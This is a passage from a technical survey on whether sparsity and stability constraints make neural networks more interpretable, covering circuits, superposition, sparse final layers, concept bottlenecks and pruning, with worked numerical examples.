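# Interpretability of Sparse and Stability-Constrained Neural Networks

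## What sparsity, stability and interpretability mean in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the outputs are mostly right. People design the procedure but do not write the rule that the trained network follows. Interpretability research tries to recover that rule, or enough of it to be useful. Most of this research looks for better ways to inspect networks as they are. A smaller line of work constrains the network so that there should be less to explain. A sparsity constraint makes most of the network's weights, activations or attention links zero. A stability constraint limits how much its outputs, explanations or internal states can change when something else changes slightly.

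It is hard to say in general whether sparsity and stability constraints make a network more interpretable, partly because "sparse", "stable" and "interpretable" each cover several properties, and a network can have one of these properties without the others.

### The parts of a network

A unit, or neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are.

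Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one list of numbers per token through all its layers. This list is the residual stream, and each entry in it is a channel. Every layer adds to the stream twice:

h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores the tokens in view, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a pair of ordinary layers that works on each token separately. Because every block only adds to the stream, the stream's final state is a sum of contributions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this additivity among the main reasons why transformers are well suited to being analysed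 part by part. Layer normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size before a block reads it. Diagrams usually omit this step, but it can enlarge activations that looked negligible.

### Three kinds of sparsity

A network has weight sparsity when most entries of its weight matrices are exactly zero, so each unit has few connections. It has activation sparsity when only a few units are active on any one input, regardless of the number of weights. It has attention sparsity when each token receives information from few other tokens.

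A network can have sparse weights without sparse activations, or the reverse. Suppose three lower units, with activations 3, 1 and 1, feed three upper ReLU units through nine possible weights. If each lower unit feeds only the upper unit directly above it, with weight 1, six of the nine weights are zero, but the upper activations are 3, 1 and 1, so every unit is active. If the other six weights are instead set to −1, no weight is zero. The upper units then receive 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, 1 − 3 − 1 = −3 and 1 − 3 − 1 = −3, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving one upper unit active. With these weights, non-negative lower activations can never activate more than one upper unit, because the activation directly below it must exceed the sum of the other two.

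An attention layer can join ten copies of either network, one at each of ten tokens. If each token draws a tenth of its information from every token, attention is as dense as it can be, and the six units in each copy don't affect this. When all the weights that produce the attention scores are zero, attention is this dense because the scores are equal. If all those weights are nonzero, the scores can be so uneven that each token attends to just one other.

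Two further uses of "sparse" cause confusion. Engineers call a mixture-of-experts model sparse because only some of its blocks run on a given token, but almost all of its weights are nonzero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), who trained language models at OpenAI with most weights at zero, therefore class mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In the theory of superposition, discussed below, a "sparse feature" is a property that rarely occurs in the data the network learns from, so this sparsity is not imposed on the network.

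### Three kinds of stability

Stability of the output has an exact form. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. In plain words, as Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, puts it, Lipschitz continuity measures the worst-case sensitivity of the outputs to small changes in the input.

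A simple example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output, f. The first hidden unit computes ReLU(5x₁), the second computes ReLU(2x₂), and the output is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. When both inputs are positive, f = 15x₁ + 8x₂, a plane whose steepest slope is √(15² + 8²) = 17. Everywhere else, at least one hidden unit outputs zero and the slope is smaller, so the network's Lipschitz constant L is 17.

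Checking every region this way is infeasible for a large network, so the usual shortcut is to multiply the layers' constants. Here the hidden layer stretches a change by at most 5, ReLU by at most 1, and the output layer by at most √(3² + 4²) = 5, which gives a bound of 25. Such a bound is never below the true constant, but here it is well above the true value of 17. Dividing the output weights by 17 would make the network 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never magnifies a change. Someone who knew only the bound would divide by 25 and get a constant of 0.68, making the function flatter than the limit requires.

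Explanation stability means that similar inputs, or retrained copies of a model, receive similar explanations. A network can have stable outputs without having stable explanations. In the example above, the inputs (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) are nearly the same, and so are their outputs, 15.08 and 15. But the gradient of the output, a standard form of explanation, changes from (15, 8) to (15, 0), so the second coordinate goes from having a substantial effect to having none. Dividing the weights by 17 shrinks both gradients but does not remove this jump.

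Barez and colleagues propose several scores for this property. One is the average similarity between the features or circuits that the same method finds under different random seeds, after matching them in each pair of runs. Another measures whether switching off a given component has the same effect when the prompt is reworded. This second score is one minus the ratio of the effect's variance across the rewordings to its mean square. Effects of 0.6 and 0.4 give a score of 0.96, while effects of +0.5 and −0.5 give zero.

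The remaining kind of stability concerns recurrent networks, which read an input step by step and keep an internal state between steps. A recurrent network is stable if a disturbance to its state dies out. In the simplest case, the state is a single number that follows the rule hₜ = a · hₜ₋₁ + xₜ. If a = 0.5, a disturbance of size 1 shrinks to about 0.001 after ten steps. If a = 1.1, the same disturbance grows to 2.6 after ten steps and about 117 after fifty, so a small difference between the starting states of two runs becomes a large one.

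### Four things that "interpretable" can mean

An older goal is to find units that each match one concept, such as a unit that is active only on dogs. These units are called monosemantic, and units that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic. The standard test for image models is network dissection, which *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho et al., 2022) describes in its survey of earlier work. Researchers take images in which people have labelled every region and compare the area where a unit is active with the area that shows a concept. The score is the intersection of the two areas divided by their union. If the unit is active on 80 pixels, the dog covers 100, and 60 pixels belong to both, the union is 120 and the score is 0.5.

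The test can find only concepts that someone has labelled. It also shows only a correlation, so Barez and colleagues add a causal condition that changing the unit's activation should change the behaviour associated with the concept. Looking for concepts in single units makes sense where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. But in the residual stream of an ordinary transformer, one could rotate all the coordinates, undo the rotation in the next weights, and have the same model with entirely different channels.

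Another standard is that circuits should be small. A circuit is a set of units (nodes) and the weights between them (edges) that together produce one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. Circuit size is the number of nodes or edges needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Gao and colleagues count edges and take the geometric mean over 20 small programming tasks. Each of their nodes is a neuron, an attention channel, or a single read from or write to a residual channel, so one neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. Counting edges favours weight-sparse networks to some extent by construction, since in a dense model almost any two nodes in adjacent positions have a nonzero weight between them. It also doesn't measure whether a person can understand the nodes, and Gao and colleagues treat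 circuit size as a proxy for interpretability.

A saliency map is the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input, drawn as a picture. It is meant to show which parts of the input drive the output, without interpreting the inside of the network. To score a map, one removes parts of the input, measures how much the output changes, and checks whether the map gave more weight to the parts that changed it most. The two-input network shows how a map can mislead. At (1, 0.01) the map is (15, 8), which suggests that the second input matters about half as much as the first, but setting the second input to zero changes the output by only 0.08, while setting the first to zero changes it by 15. The gradient measures the effect of a small further change in an input, not how much its present value contributes. Barez and colleagues list other problems with saliency methods: different methods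 give substantially different pictures of the same prediction, and some produce nearly the same picture when the model's parameters change.

Users of an explanation presumably want to know what the model will do next. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps by asking people to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation. The explanation's utility is the difference in accuracy. If people guess right 55% of the time without it and 70% with it, its utility is 15 points. A related measure is how much more often people manage to repair an error when they have the explanation. These scores are the most expensive to collect because they need human subjects, and a high score does not guarantee that the explanation is true. Barez and colleagues complain that the field tends to reward explanations that persuade over explanations that match what the model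 computes, and call for tests of both.

### Ablation and the search for circuits

Evidence about circuits comes mostly from ablation, which overrides a unit's activation to see what depends on it. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a broad dataset. The choice matters when a unit's activation stays near 5 on every input. The unit carries almost no information, but the later layers were trained with that value present, so zero ablation would make the unit look important. Mean ablation keeps the activation near 5 and removes only its variation.

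Mean ablation is also flawed, because it can set a unit to a value the unit never takes. A unit that is always either 0 or 10 may have a mean of 5, for example, and later layers may respond oddly to that value. Gao and colleagues accept this risk because they expect implausible values to harm performance much more often than they help, which would make circuits look larger than they are. That seems right as a tendency, but they argue for it rather than measure it.

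Ablation can measure how sufficient and how necessary a circuit is for a task. If the full model scores 0.90 and still scores 0.81 when everything outside the circuit is ablated, the circuit's sufficiency is 0.81/0.90 = 0.9. If the model scores 0.18 when only the circuit is ablated, the circuit's necessity is 1 − 0.18/0.90 = 0.8. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically account for 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

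Finding the circuit means searching among the 2ⁿ possible subsets of a model's n nodes, which learned masks make tractable. Räuker and colleagues already describe masks that cover as many weights as possible while preserving performance on some subset of the data. Gao and colleagues apply the masks to nodes instead.

Each node gets a number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive the mask is on and the node works normally. If not, the node stays frozen at its mean, for every token and every prompt. The weights of the model do not change. Gradient descent adjusts only the mask numbers, to minimise

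task loss + λ · (number of nodes kept).

The penalty λ sets how much a node must reduce the task loss to be worth keeping. Gao and colleagues begin tuning λ at 0.0001, where a node is worth keeping only if losing it would raise the task loss by more than 0.0001. An on/off switch has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't train it directly. On the backward pass, the algorithm instead uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. After training, a search adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just meets a target loss, which is 0.15 in most of their experiments.

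The resulting circuits were much smaller than those Gao and colleagues got by ranking nodes by gradient and keeping the top ones. But the method needs a lot of tuning. They ran 256 searches for each pair of model and task, and the early ones gave poor results. A measured circuit size is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest possible circuit, and how close it comes depends on how well the search went. The penalty also removes backups. If two nodes do the same job, dropping one doesn't hurt performance, so the circuit will omit a part that the full model uses.

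### Superposition

The main theoretical reason why units fail to match concepts is superposition, the storing of more features than there are units, so that features overlap. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Two units have to store three features, and the network assigns them three directions, equally spaced around a circle:

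red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2).

We can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applying ReLU. Pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others, and ReLU sets the negatives to zero, which recovers the input exactly. Red and green together give 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the right two features come out at half strength. All three at full strength add up to (0, 0), so every feature reads as zero. Because equal amounts of the three features cancel, a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3).

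When at most two colours are present, each point represents only one mixture, but the simple read-out can still fail. With red at 1 and green at 0.4, it gives −0.1 for green, which ReLU sets to zero.

In the same arrangement, the individual units are hard to interpret. The first unit is 1 for red and −1/2 for both green and blue. The second is 0 for red and takes opposite signs for green and blue. Neither unit corresponds to a single colour, although together they represent all three.

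Networks learn such arrangements on their own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so overlap causes little interference and lets the network store more features in the same space.

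Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a network with d units and well-spread feature directions can identify every combination of up to roughly √d simultaneous features. When features switch on at random, it can identify almost all combinations of up to roughly d/log n features, where n is the total number of features.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. Many of their units are polysemantic, as superposition predicts, but Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic units do not prove superposition. They cite work in which such units appeared even though the network had enough units to give every feature its own.

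### Why the constraints might help, or hurt

A sparse network should be easier to interpret because it has fewer connections to trace. Two layers of 1,000 units have a million possible weights between them. If one in a thousand is nonzero, as in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, a unit has one incoming connection on average, which a person can follow. Gao and colleagues add that spreading a concept over many channels takes many connections, so limiting connections should push the model to represent each concept in few channels. The residual stream channels of a weight-sparse model, unlike those of a dense model, are also not an arbitrary choice of coordinates, because rotating the stream would remove the zeros from the weights.

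Sparsity could also make units harder to interpret, because a network that does the same job with fewer parts may give each part more to do. If only one of ten units can be on at a time, the units can signal ten things (ignoring how strongly the unit is on). If the task needs fifty, each unit has to stand for five. Consistent with this, Räuker and colleagues relate an observation that units in some networks started out monosemantic and became polysemantic during training, perhaps because packing several concepts into one unit is efficient. They also warn that sparse weights can simplify the connections between units without making any single unit clearer.

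Much of this disagreement seems to depend on width. Removing weights from a network of fixed size reduces its capacity, which should increase the pressure to pack features together. Gao and colleagues instead widen the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, which gives the features more room. Both procedures produce "a sparse network", but there is no strong reason to expect the same result from them.

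One argument links stability to interpretability through superposition. In the colour example, the read-out for red is r − g/2 − b/2, where r, g and b are the strengths of the three colours. An attacker who adds 0.1 of green and 0.1 of blue lowers the network's estimate of red by 0.1 without changing the red itself. The same attack would not affect the estimate of red in a network with one unit per colour. Elhage and colleagues infer that a network must give up some of the overlap between its features to resist small hostile changes. It should then be easier to interpret but somewhat worse at its task, since it stores fewer features. They are tentative about this because there are good explanations of such attacks that do not involve superposition.

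If disturbances in a recurrent network shrink by half at every step, an input from ten steps ago has less than a thousandth of its original influence, so an explanation of the network's present state can leave it out. The same property limits what the network can remember, which makes it unsuitable for some tasks.

The case for stability is weakest for explanations. Limiting the slope of the output keeps the values in a saliency map small, but the map can still change abruptly between similar inputs, as in the two-input network. A stable map can also be uninformative. For example, a method that only traced the outlines in each image would give similar explanations for similar inputs and identical ones for retrained copies, but those explanations would contain no information about the network.

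## Making only the final layer sparse

The simplest way to impose sparsity is to replace only the last layer of a trained network with a sparse one. In most classifiers, the earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, the deep features, and the last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of them. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 deep features. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so a ResNet-50 trained on it has about two million weights in its last layer, and every class score depends on every feature. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, refitted this layer so that each score depends on a few dozen features or fewer. The features themselves stay unchanged, unlike in pruning and sparse training, which change the whole network and are covered in later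 sections.

### The elastic net

The refitting uses the elastic net, an old method from statistics. For a single numerical output y, it chooses the weights β and the bias β₀ that minimise

(1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − xᵢ·β)² + λ [ α‖β‖₁ + ½(1 − α)‖β‖₂² ].

Here N is the number of examples and xᵢ lists the deep features of example i, rescaled so that each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ‖β‖₂² is the sum of their squares. For classification, the usual loss replaces the squared error, and the penalty stays the same.

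The absolute values are what produce zeros. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and α = 1. Each weight then starts from the value it would have without a penalty and moves towards zero by λ, stopping if it gets there. With unpenalised weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3, the path looks like this:

| λ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
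| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared term alone would divide every weight by 1 + λ, which never gives zero. It is included because it tends to bring in correlated features together. Wong and colleagues set α to 0.99, so the absolute values dominate. They fit the layer at 100 values of λ, starting with one so large that only the bias is nonzero, and then pick a solution that balances accuracy against sparsity. Fitting all 100 for ImageNet takes about six hours on one graphics processor.

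Suppose the three features belong to the class "quill" and respond to feathery textures, glass bottles and wheels. At λ = 0.2, an image with activations of 2, 1 and −1 (in standard deviations from the average) gets a score of

0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + (−0.1) × (−1) = 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.6,

ignoring the bias. The feathers supply three quarters of it. If the runner-up class scores 1.4 and doesn't use the bottle feature, then an average bottle activation would lower the quill score to 1.3 and change the prediction. These contributions add up exactly to the score, which the gradients in a saliency map generally do not.

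### Accuracy with fewer features

Wong and colleagues tried this on ResNet-50 image classifiers and on BERT, a language model that they used to classify film reviews and online comments. For each task they chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. They also measured how well each layer does with only its largest weights, ten per class for images and five for text. The results, in per cent correct, were:

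| Task | Dense layer | Dense, largest weights only | Sparse layer | Sparse, largest weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 61.2 | 29.0 | 60.0 | 45.8 |
| Ten kinds of scene | 83.3 | 83.6 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Film-review sentiment | 91.5 | 53.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 55.4 | 82.5 | 82.3 |

The ordinary ImageNet classifier lost less than two percentage points of accuracy when it was cut from 2,048 features per class to between 20 and 30, while the scene classifier lost six.

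The final layer needs refitting because the largest weights of a dense layer don't reliably explain its predictions. In the sentiment results, someone who studied the dense layer's top five features would learn almost nothing about how the classifier works. Those features alone give 53.1% accuracy, barely above chance, and the layer still reaches 91.3% when they are removed.

### Whether people can predict the model

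The main evidence that the sparse layer is easier to understand comes from an experiment with online workers. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Wong and colleagues picked five features at random from those with substantial weight and showed workers feature visualisations, synthetic images that strongly activate a feature. The workers saw each feature's weight but not the name of the class, and chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The right answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability of the class, whether or not it belonged to that class.

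The workers chose correctly 63.02% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.61% with the dense layer, where guessing would give 33.33%. They could not have done this well with the sparse layer just by recognising the object, because they still scored 57.33% when the right answer was a photograph from another class.

Both layers used the same deep features, so the comparison isolates the weights fairly well. But the sparse layer used about 39 features per class, and five of those are a much larger share of the explanation than five of 2,048. The result shows that a small sample of features is informative for a sparse layer but not for a dense one. This is useful because nobody is going to read 2,048 visualisations. The network was also adversarially trained, and Wong and colleagues note that visualisations of ordinary networks are often hard to read, so both that training and sparsity probably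 contributed to the 63%.

### Finding faults

Wong and colleagues were mostly interested in debugging. One of their cases is a BERT model that other researchers had retrained to stop it from treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer showed that the retraining had overcorrected, since such words made up 43% of those associated with its non-toxic features. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments changed their classification to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The same addition worked 62.2% of the time on the original model with its dense layer, which matters because refitting the layer creates a different classifier that may have different faults.

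Workers looked at photographs from two classes that share a feature and described what the photographs had in common. They found a common pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one, and said whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. Patterns in the surroundings may reflect spurious correlations, and editing them into other photographs produced counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that change the prediction. Adding a chain-link fence could change the prediction to "ballplayer", and adding water could change it to "snorkel". In film reviews, replacing a word with one that had the opposite effect on the same feature flipped the sparse classifier's prediction 73.1% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the dense classifier.

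The sparse layer also helps explain mistakes. In over 30% of the sparse ImageNet classifier's errors, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. Workers who saw such images without the true or predicted labels said that this feature was present 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature, which suggests that many of these errors had a visible cause.

### Features that nobody has explained

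A sparse last layer shows how the score follows from the features, but not how the network computes those features. If the "glass bottle" feature also responds to wet pavement, the explanation will be wrong on rainy streets even though the score is calculated correctly. The elastic net selects features that predict the class, whether or not they are monosemantic.

Freezing the network also limits how few features each class can use without a large loss of accuracy. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, aim for five per class, on the grounds that people can't consider many more at once. Refitting only the last layer of a ResNet-50 to meet that target lowers its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 58.0%. Their method lets the features change and reaches 74.2%. It selects 50 features and gives each class exactly five of them, all with weight 1. An optimiser favours features that correlate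 with the class and avoids near-duplicates, and no two classes may have the same five. The rest of the network is then trained with this assignment fixed.

This makes classes easy to compare. For example, the model's Rottweiler and Doberman classes differ only in a feature that responds to the head. But the features are no longer those of the original network, so this is a new classifier rather than an explanation of the old one. Norrenbrock and colleagues also expect some features to remain polysemantic, and do not try to measure how well each one matches a human concept. As a compromise, *DINO-QPM* (2026) keeps a large pretrained vision network frozen and trains a small transformation to supply the features for a similar binary layer.

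### Concept bottlenecks with sparse heads

Another response is to give the features names in advance. A concept bottleneck model first predicts whether concepts such as "striped chest" are present, then predicts the class from those concepts alone. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) build such a model from an existing classifier. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the classifier's deep features as a few active entries from a larger dictionary. A multimodal language model names each entry and labels about 1,000 images for it. They then train a layer to predict the named concepts and an elastic net to predict the classes from those concepts.

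To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues count the concepts needed to cover 95% of the absolute contributions to a class score. In the quill example, the feathers and the bottle cover 1.5 out of 1.6, or 94%, so reaching 95% takes three concepts. With an average of five concepts, their model scores 72.18% on ImageNet, compared with 76.15% for the original classifier.

However, high accuracy does not show that the concepts mean what their names suggest. A bottleneck can leak, meaning that its concept layer passes on class information that the concept labels do not contain. If there are as many concepts as deep features, even a random, untrained concept layer can preserve all the information in the features, and a dense final layer can recover it. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) analysed such random layers and proposed limiting the number of concepts per class. This sparsity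 reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. De Santis and colleagues found that the original VLG-CBM procedure, which labels a concept only on images of its assigned classes, matched the unrestricted classifier on bird photographs with one or two concepts per prediction, even when the concepts were random words. A concept that is positive for only one class is practically a label for that class. In their own model, real concepts outperformed random words at three to five concepts per decision, but the gap mostly vanished at ten or more.

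*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. Accuracy should fall to chance, since the shuffled labels carry no information about the images. A popular design, the label-free concept bottleneck, leaked strongly in these tests because its final layer used the exact strength of each concept's activation. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) addresses leakage by splitting the decision into a hierarchy. With m decision points, keeping the classes separable takes about m times as many random concepts.

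The concepts can also be wrong. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) checked them against human annotations of bird photographs. A label-free model classified 70.1% of the birds correctly with 96% of its 312 concepts inactive, but only 17% of the active concepts, about two out of twelve, were correct. The test may be somewhat unfair to this design, which was meant for larger, automatically generated concept sets. Still, a model trained on the annotations reached 77.5% accuracy at nearly the same sparsity, and 54% of its active concepts were correct.

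Panousis and Marcos also asked 50 people to judge from the active concepts whether a model had classified an image correctly. Average trust in a model correlated strongly with the precision of its concepts (0.94) and less clearly with sparsity (0.63, not statistically significant). The correlation between trust and accuracy was −0.47, also not significant. People reasonably trusted models whose concepts fitted the image, but there is no sign that this led them to the more accurate models.

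*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether concepts improve people's decisions. Its 705 participants classified emails or sparrow photographs with help from a six-concept model that was right 80% of the time. On the sparrows, participants scored 73% alone, 79% with the model's answer, 82% when they also saw the concepts, and 83% when they could change them. The last three scores did not differ significantly. Participants who did change concepts scored 86%, but they may have been more motivated. Seeing concepts helped most clearly on emails the model got wrong, where participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 68%.

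### Sums of one-input functions

The problem of unexplained features disappears if the features are the inputs themselves, and the inputs already mean something, such as income or blood pressure. Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees*, propose a network of this kind, SparXnet, which computes

F(x) = β + Σₖ θₖ fₖ(Σᵤ Wₖᵤ xᵤ), for k = 1, …, K.

Each fₖ is a small neural network with one input and one output. The selection weights Wₖᵤ are positive and sum to one for each k, and training pushes them towards a single input. If that succeeds, the model is a sum of at most K curves, each of which can be plotted. On credit data, for example, the curve for interest rates shows the risk of default rising sharply once the rate exceeds 20%.

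The guarantee is that if each fₖ has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the number of examples needed to come within ε of the best such model grows roughly as KL²/ε². This number depends only logarithmically on the number of candidate inputs and does not depend on the size of the small networks. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best fit to the data, and it bounds the prediction error but does not ensure that the model selects the right inputs.

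In a synthetic test with one informative input and two to five irrelevant ones, SparXnet always found the right input. Its mean squared error stayed near 0.005, while an ordinary network's ranged from 0.03 to 0.42. The results on real data are less impressive. Ledent and Liu describe SparXnet as among the top three of six methods on every dataset, but it ranked fourth on heart disease in their results. Plain logistic regression, which is even easier to interpret, beat it on four of the six datasets.

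A sum of one-input functions also can't represent interactions. Suppose two drugs each raise a patient's score from 0 to 1 when taken alone, but cancel out when taken together. An additive model must give a score of 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 for both drugs, whatever the shape of its curves, but the correct score is 0. SparXnet can represent this interaction if one of its functions receives the average of the two inputs, with f(0) = 0, f(½) = 1 and f(1) = 0. Ledent and Liu acknowledge that the selection weights sometimes mix inputs in this way, which can improve accuracy, but the curve then no longer shows the effect of any single input.

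## Pruning a trained network

Refitting the last layer leaves the rest of the network dense. Pruning sets most of the weights throughout a trained network to zero, and more training usually follows to recover lost accuracy. So far there is little evidence that pruning makes networks easier to interpret. If it did, engineers would get that benefit without extra work, since they already prune networks to save memory and computation.

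### Choosing the weights to remove

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, either within each layer or across the whole network. A small weight usually adds little to a unit's sum, but its contribution also depends on the size of the input it multiplies. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore introduced Wanda, which gives the weight from input j to unit i the score

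Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂,

where Xⱼ lists the values that input j takes over a set of sample data. Wanda ranks the incoming weights of each unit separately and removes the lowest, so every unit in a layer loses the same share of its connections.

Suppose a unit has four inputs and pruning must remove two of its weights. An input's typical size here is its root mean square, which is proportional to ‖Xⱼ‖₂ and so gives the same ranking.

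| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Typical size of input | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 10 |
| Wanda score | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Magnitude pruning removes the weights on inputs 3 and 4, while Wanda removes those on inputs 1 and 2. If every input is positive and has its typical size, the unit's sum before pruning is 0.08 − 0.12 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.56. Wanda changes the sum to 1.6, and magnitude pruning changes it to −0.04.

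Such uneven inputs are common in large language models, where a few channels carry values about 100 times larger than the rest. When Sun and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights without retraining the model, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda.

### Lottery tickets and rewinding

The simplest way to recover accuracy after pruning is to fine-tune the surviving weights from their trained values. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, instead reset the surviving weights to the random values they had before training, and trained the smaller network again. On small image tasks, networks with at most 10 to 20% of the original weights matched the full network's accuracy. When the same connections started from new random values, they learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy. Frankle and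 Carbin concluded that a dense network contains small subnetworks, which they called winning tickets, that happen to start with good values.

Rewinding the weights to their initial values failed on deeper networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, fixed this by rewinding to a point early in training instead. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they rewound to the sixth of 90 passes through the data and removed 80% of the weights without losing accuracy. Each round of pruning consists of training the network, removing some weights and rewinding the rest. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, 16.8% (0.8⁸) are left after eight rounds.

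The choice of recovery method may affect interpretability. A rewound network repeats nearly all of its training and can learn features that suit its smaller size, while a briefly fine-tuned network keeps roughly the features it already had.

### Counting units that match concepts

The first test of whether pruning helps interpretability used network dissection, which scores units by how well they match labelled concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (*Network Dissection*, 2017) assembled images with labels for about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, they found the activation level it exceeded at only 0.5% of image positions. They enlarged its activation map to the size of the image, marked the area above that level, and computed the intersection over union with every concept, summing the areas over the whole dataset. A unit counts as a detector for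 its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

This threshold is low. If a unit is active on 100 pixels and the concept covers 160, an overlap of 10 pixels gives 10/250 = 0.04, although 90% of the unit's active area lies outside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes how many units pass but not how networks rank. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units pass even at this threshold, and that a match does not show that the network uses the unit to recognise the concept.

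The method does detect a property of single units. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the coordinates of a layer with 256 units, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The rotated layer contains the same information, so a network can lose this kind of interpretability without losing accuracy.

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) considered three possible effects of pruning: it might remove parameters that obscure a simpler function, force the network to squeeze concepts together, or make no difference. They pruned ResNet-50 in rounds of 20%, with rewinding, and dissected 2,048 units in its last group of layers. They used a cut-off of 0.05 and repeated the experiment from three random starting points.

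Their results support the third possibility. Pruning never increased the number of concept-matching units. The number held steady, and accuracy matched the original network's, until 16.8% of the weights remained. With further pruning, both declined, and concepts for whole objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler ones.

The totals understate how much individual units changed. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that originally matched a concept still matched one, and about 70% of those matched the same one, so only a little over half kept their original concept. Frankle and Bau did not report these figures for a dense network retrained from the same early point, so it is unclear how much of this change pruning caused.

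Another measure of single units gave a similar result, though like network dissection it would miss any benefit in the connections between units. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) scored units of a pruned GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, by how easily one could predict from example images which new images would activate them. They used an automatic measure of visual similarity in place of human judges. The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was 0.092, which was not significant. Networks with near-chance accuracy could still score highly, because a unit that responds only to a colour is easy to predict even if the network classifies images poorly.

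Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, pruned a smaller network, ResNet-18, reset the remaining weights to their random starting values, and examined the units before retraining. The share of interpretable units rose as pruning progressed, even though the only change to the weights was that more of them were zero. This suggests that the pattern of removed weights holds some of what the network learned. But the concepts gained were simple ones such as colours, and these networks were still untrained, so the rise doesn't conflict with Frankle and Bau's finding about trained networks.

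### Saliency maps and concepts after pruning

Later studies looked at explanations of whole predictions, using saliency maps and other attribution maps, which score each pixel by its importance. The studies' results vary a good deal.

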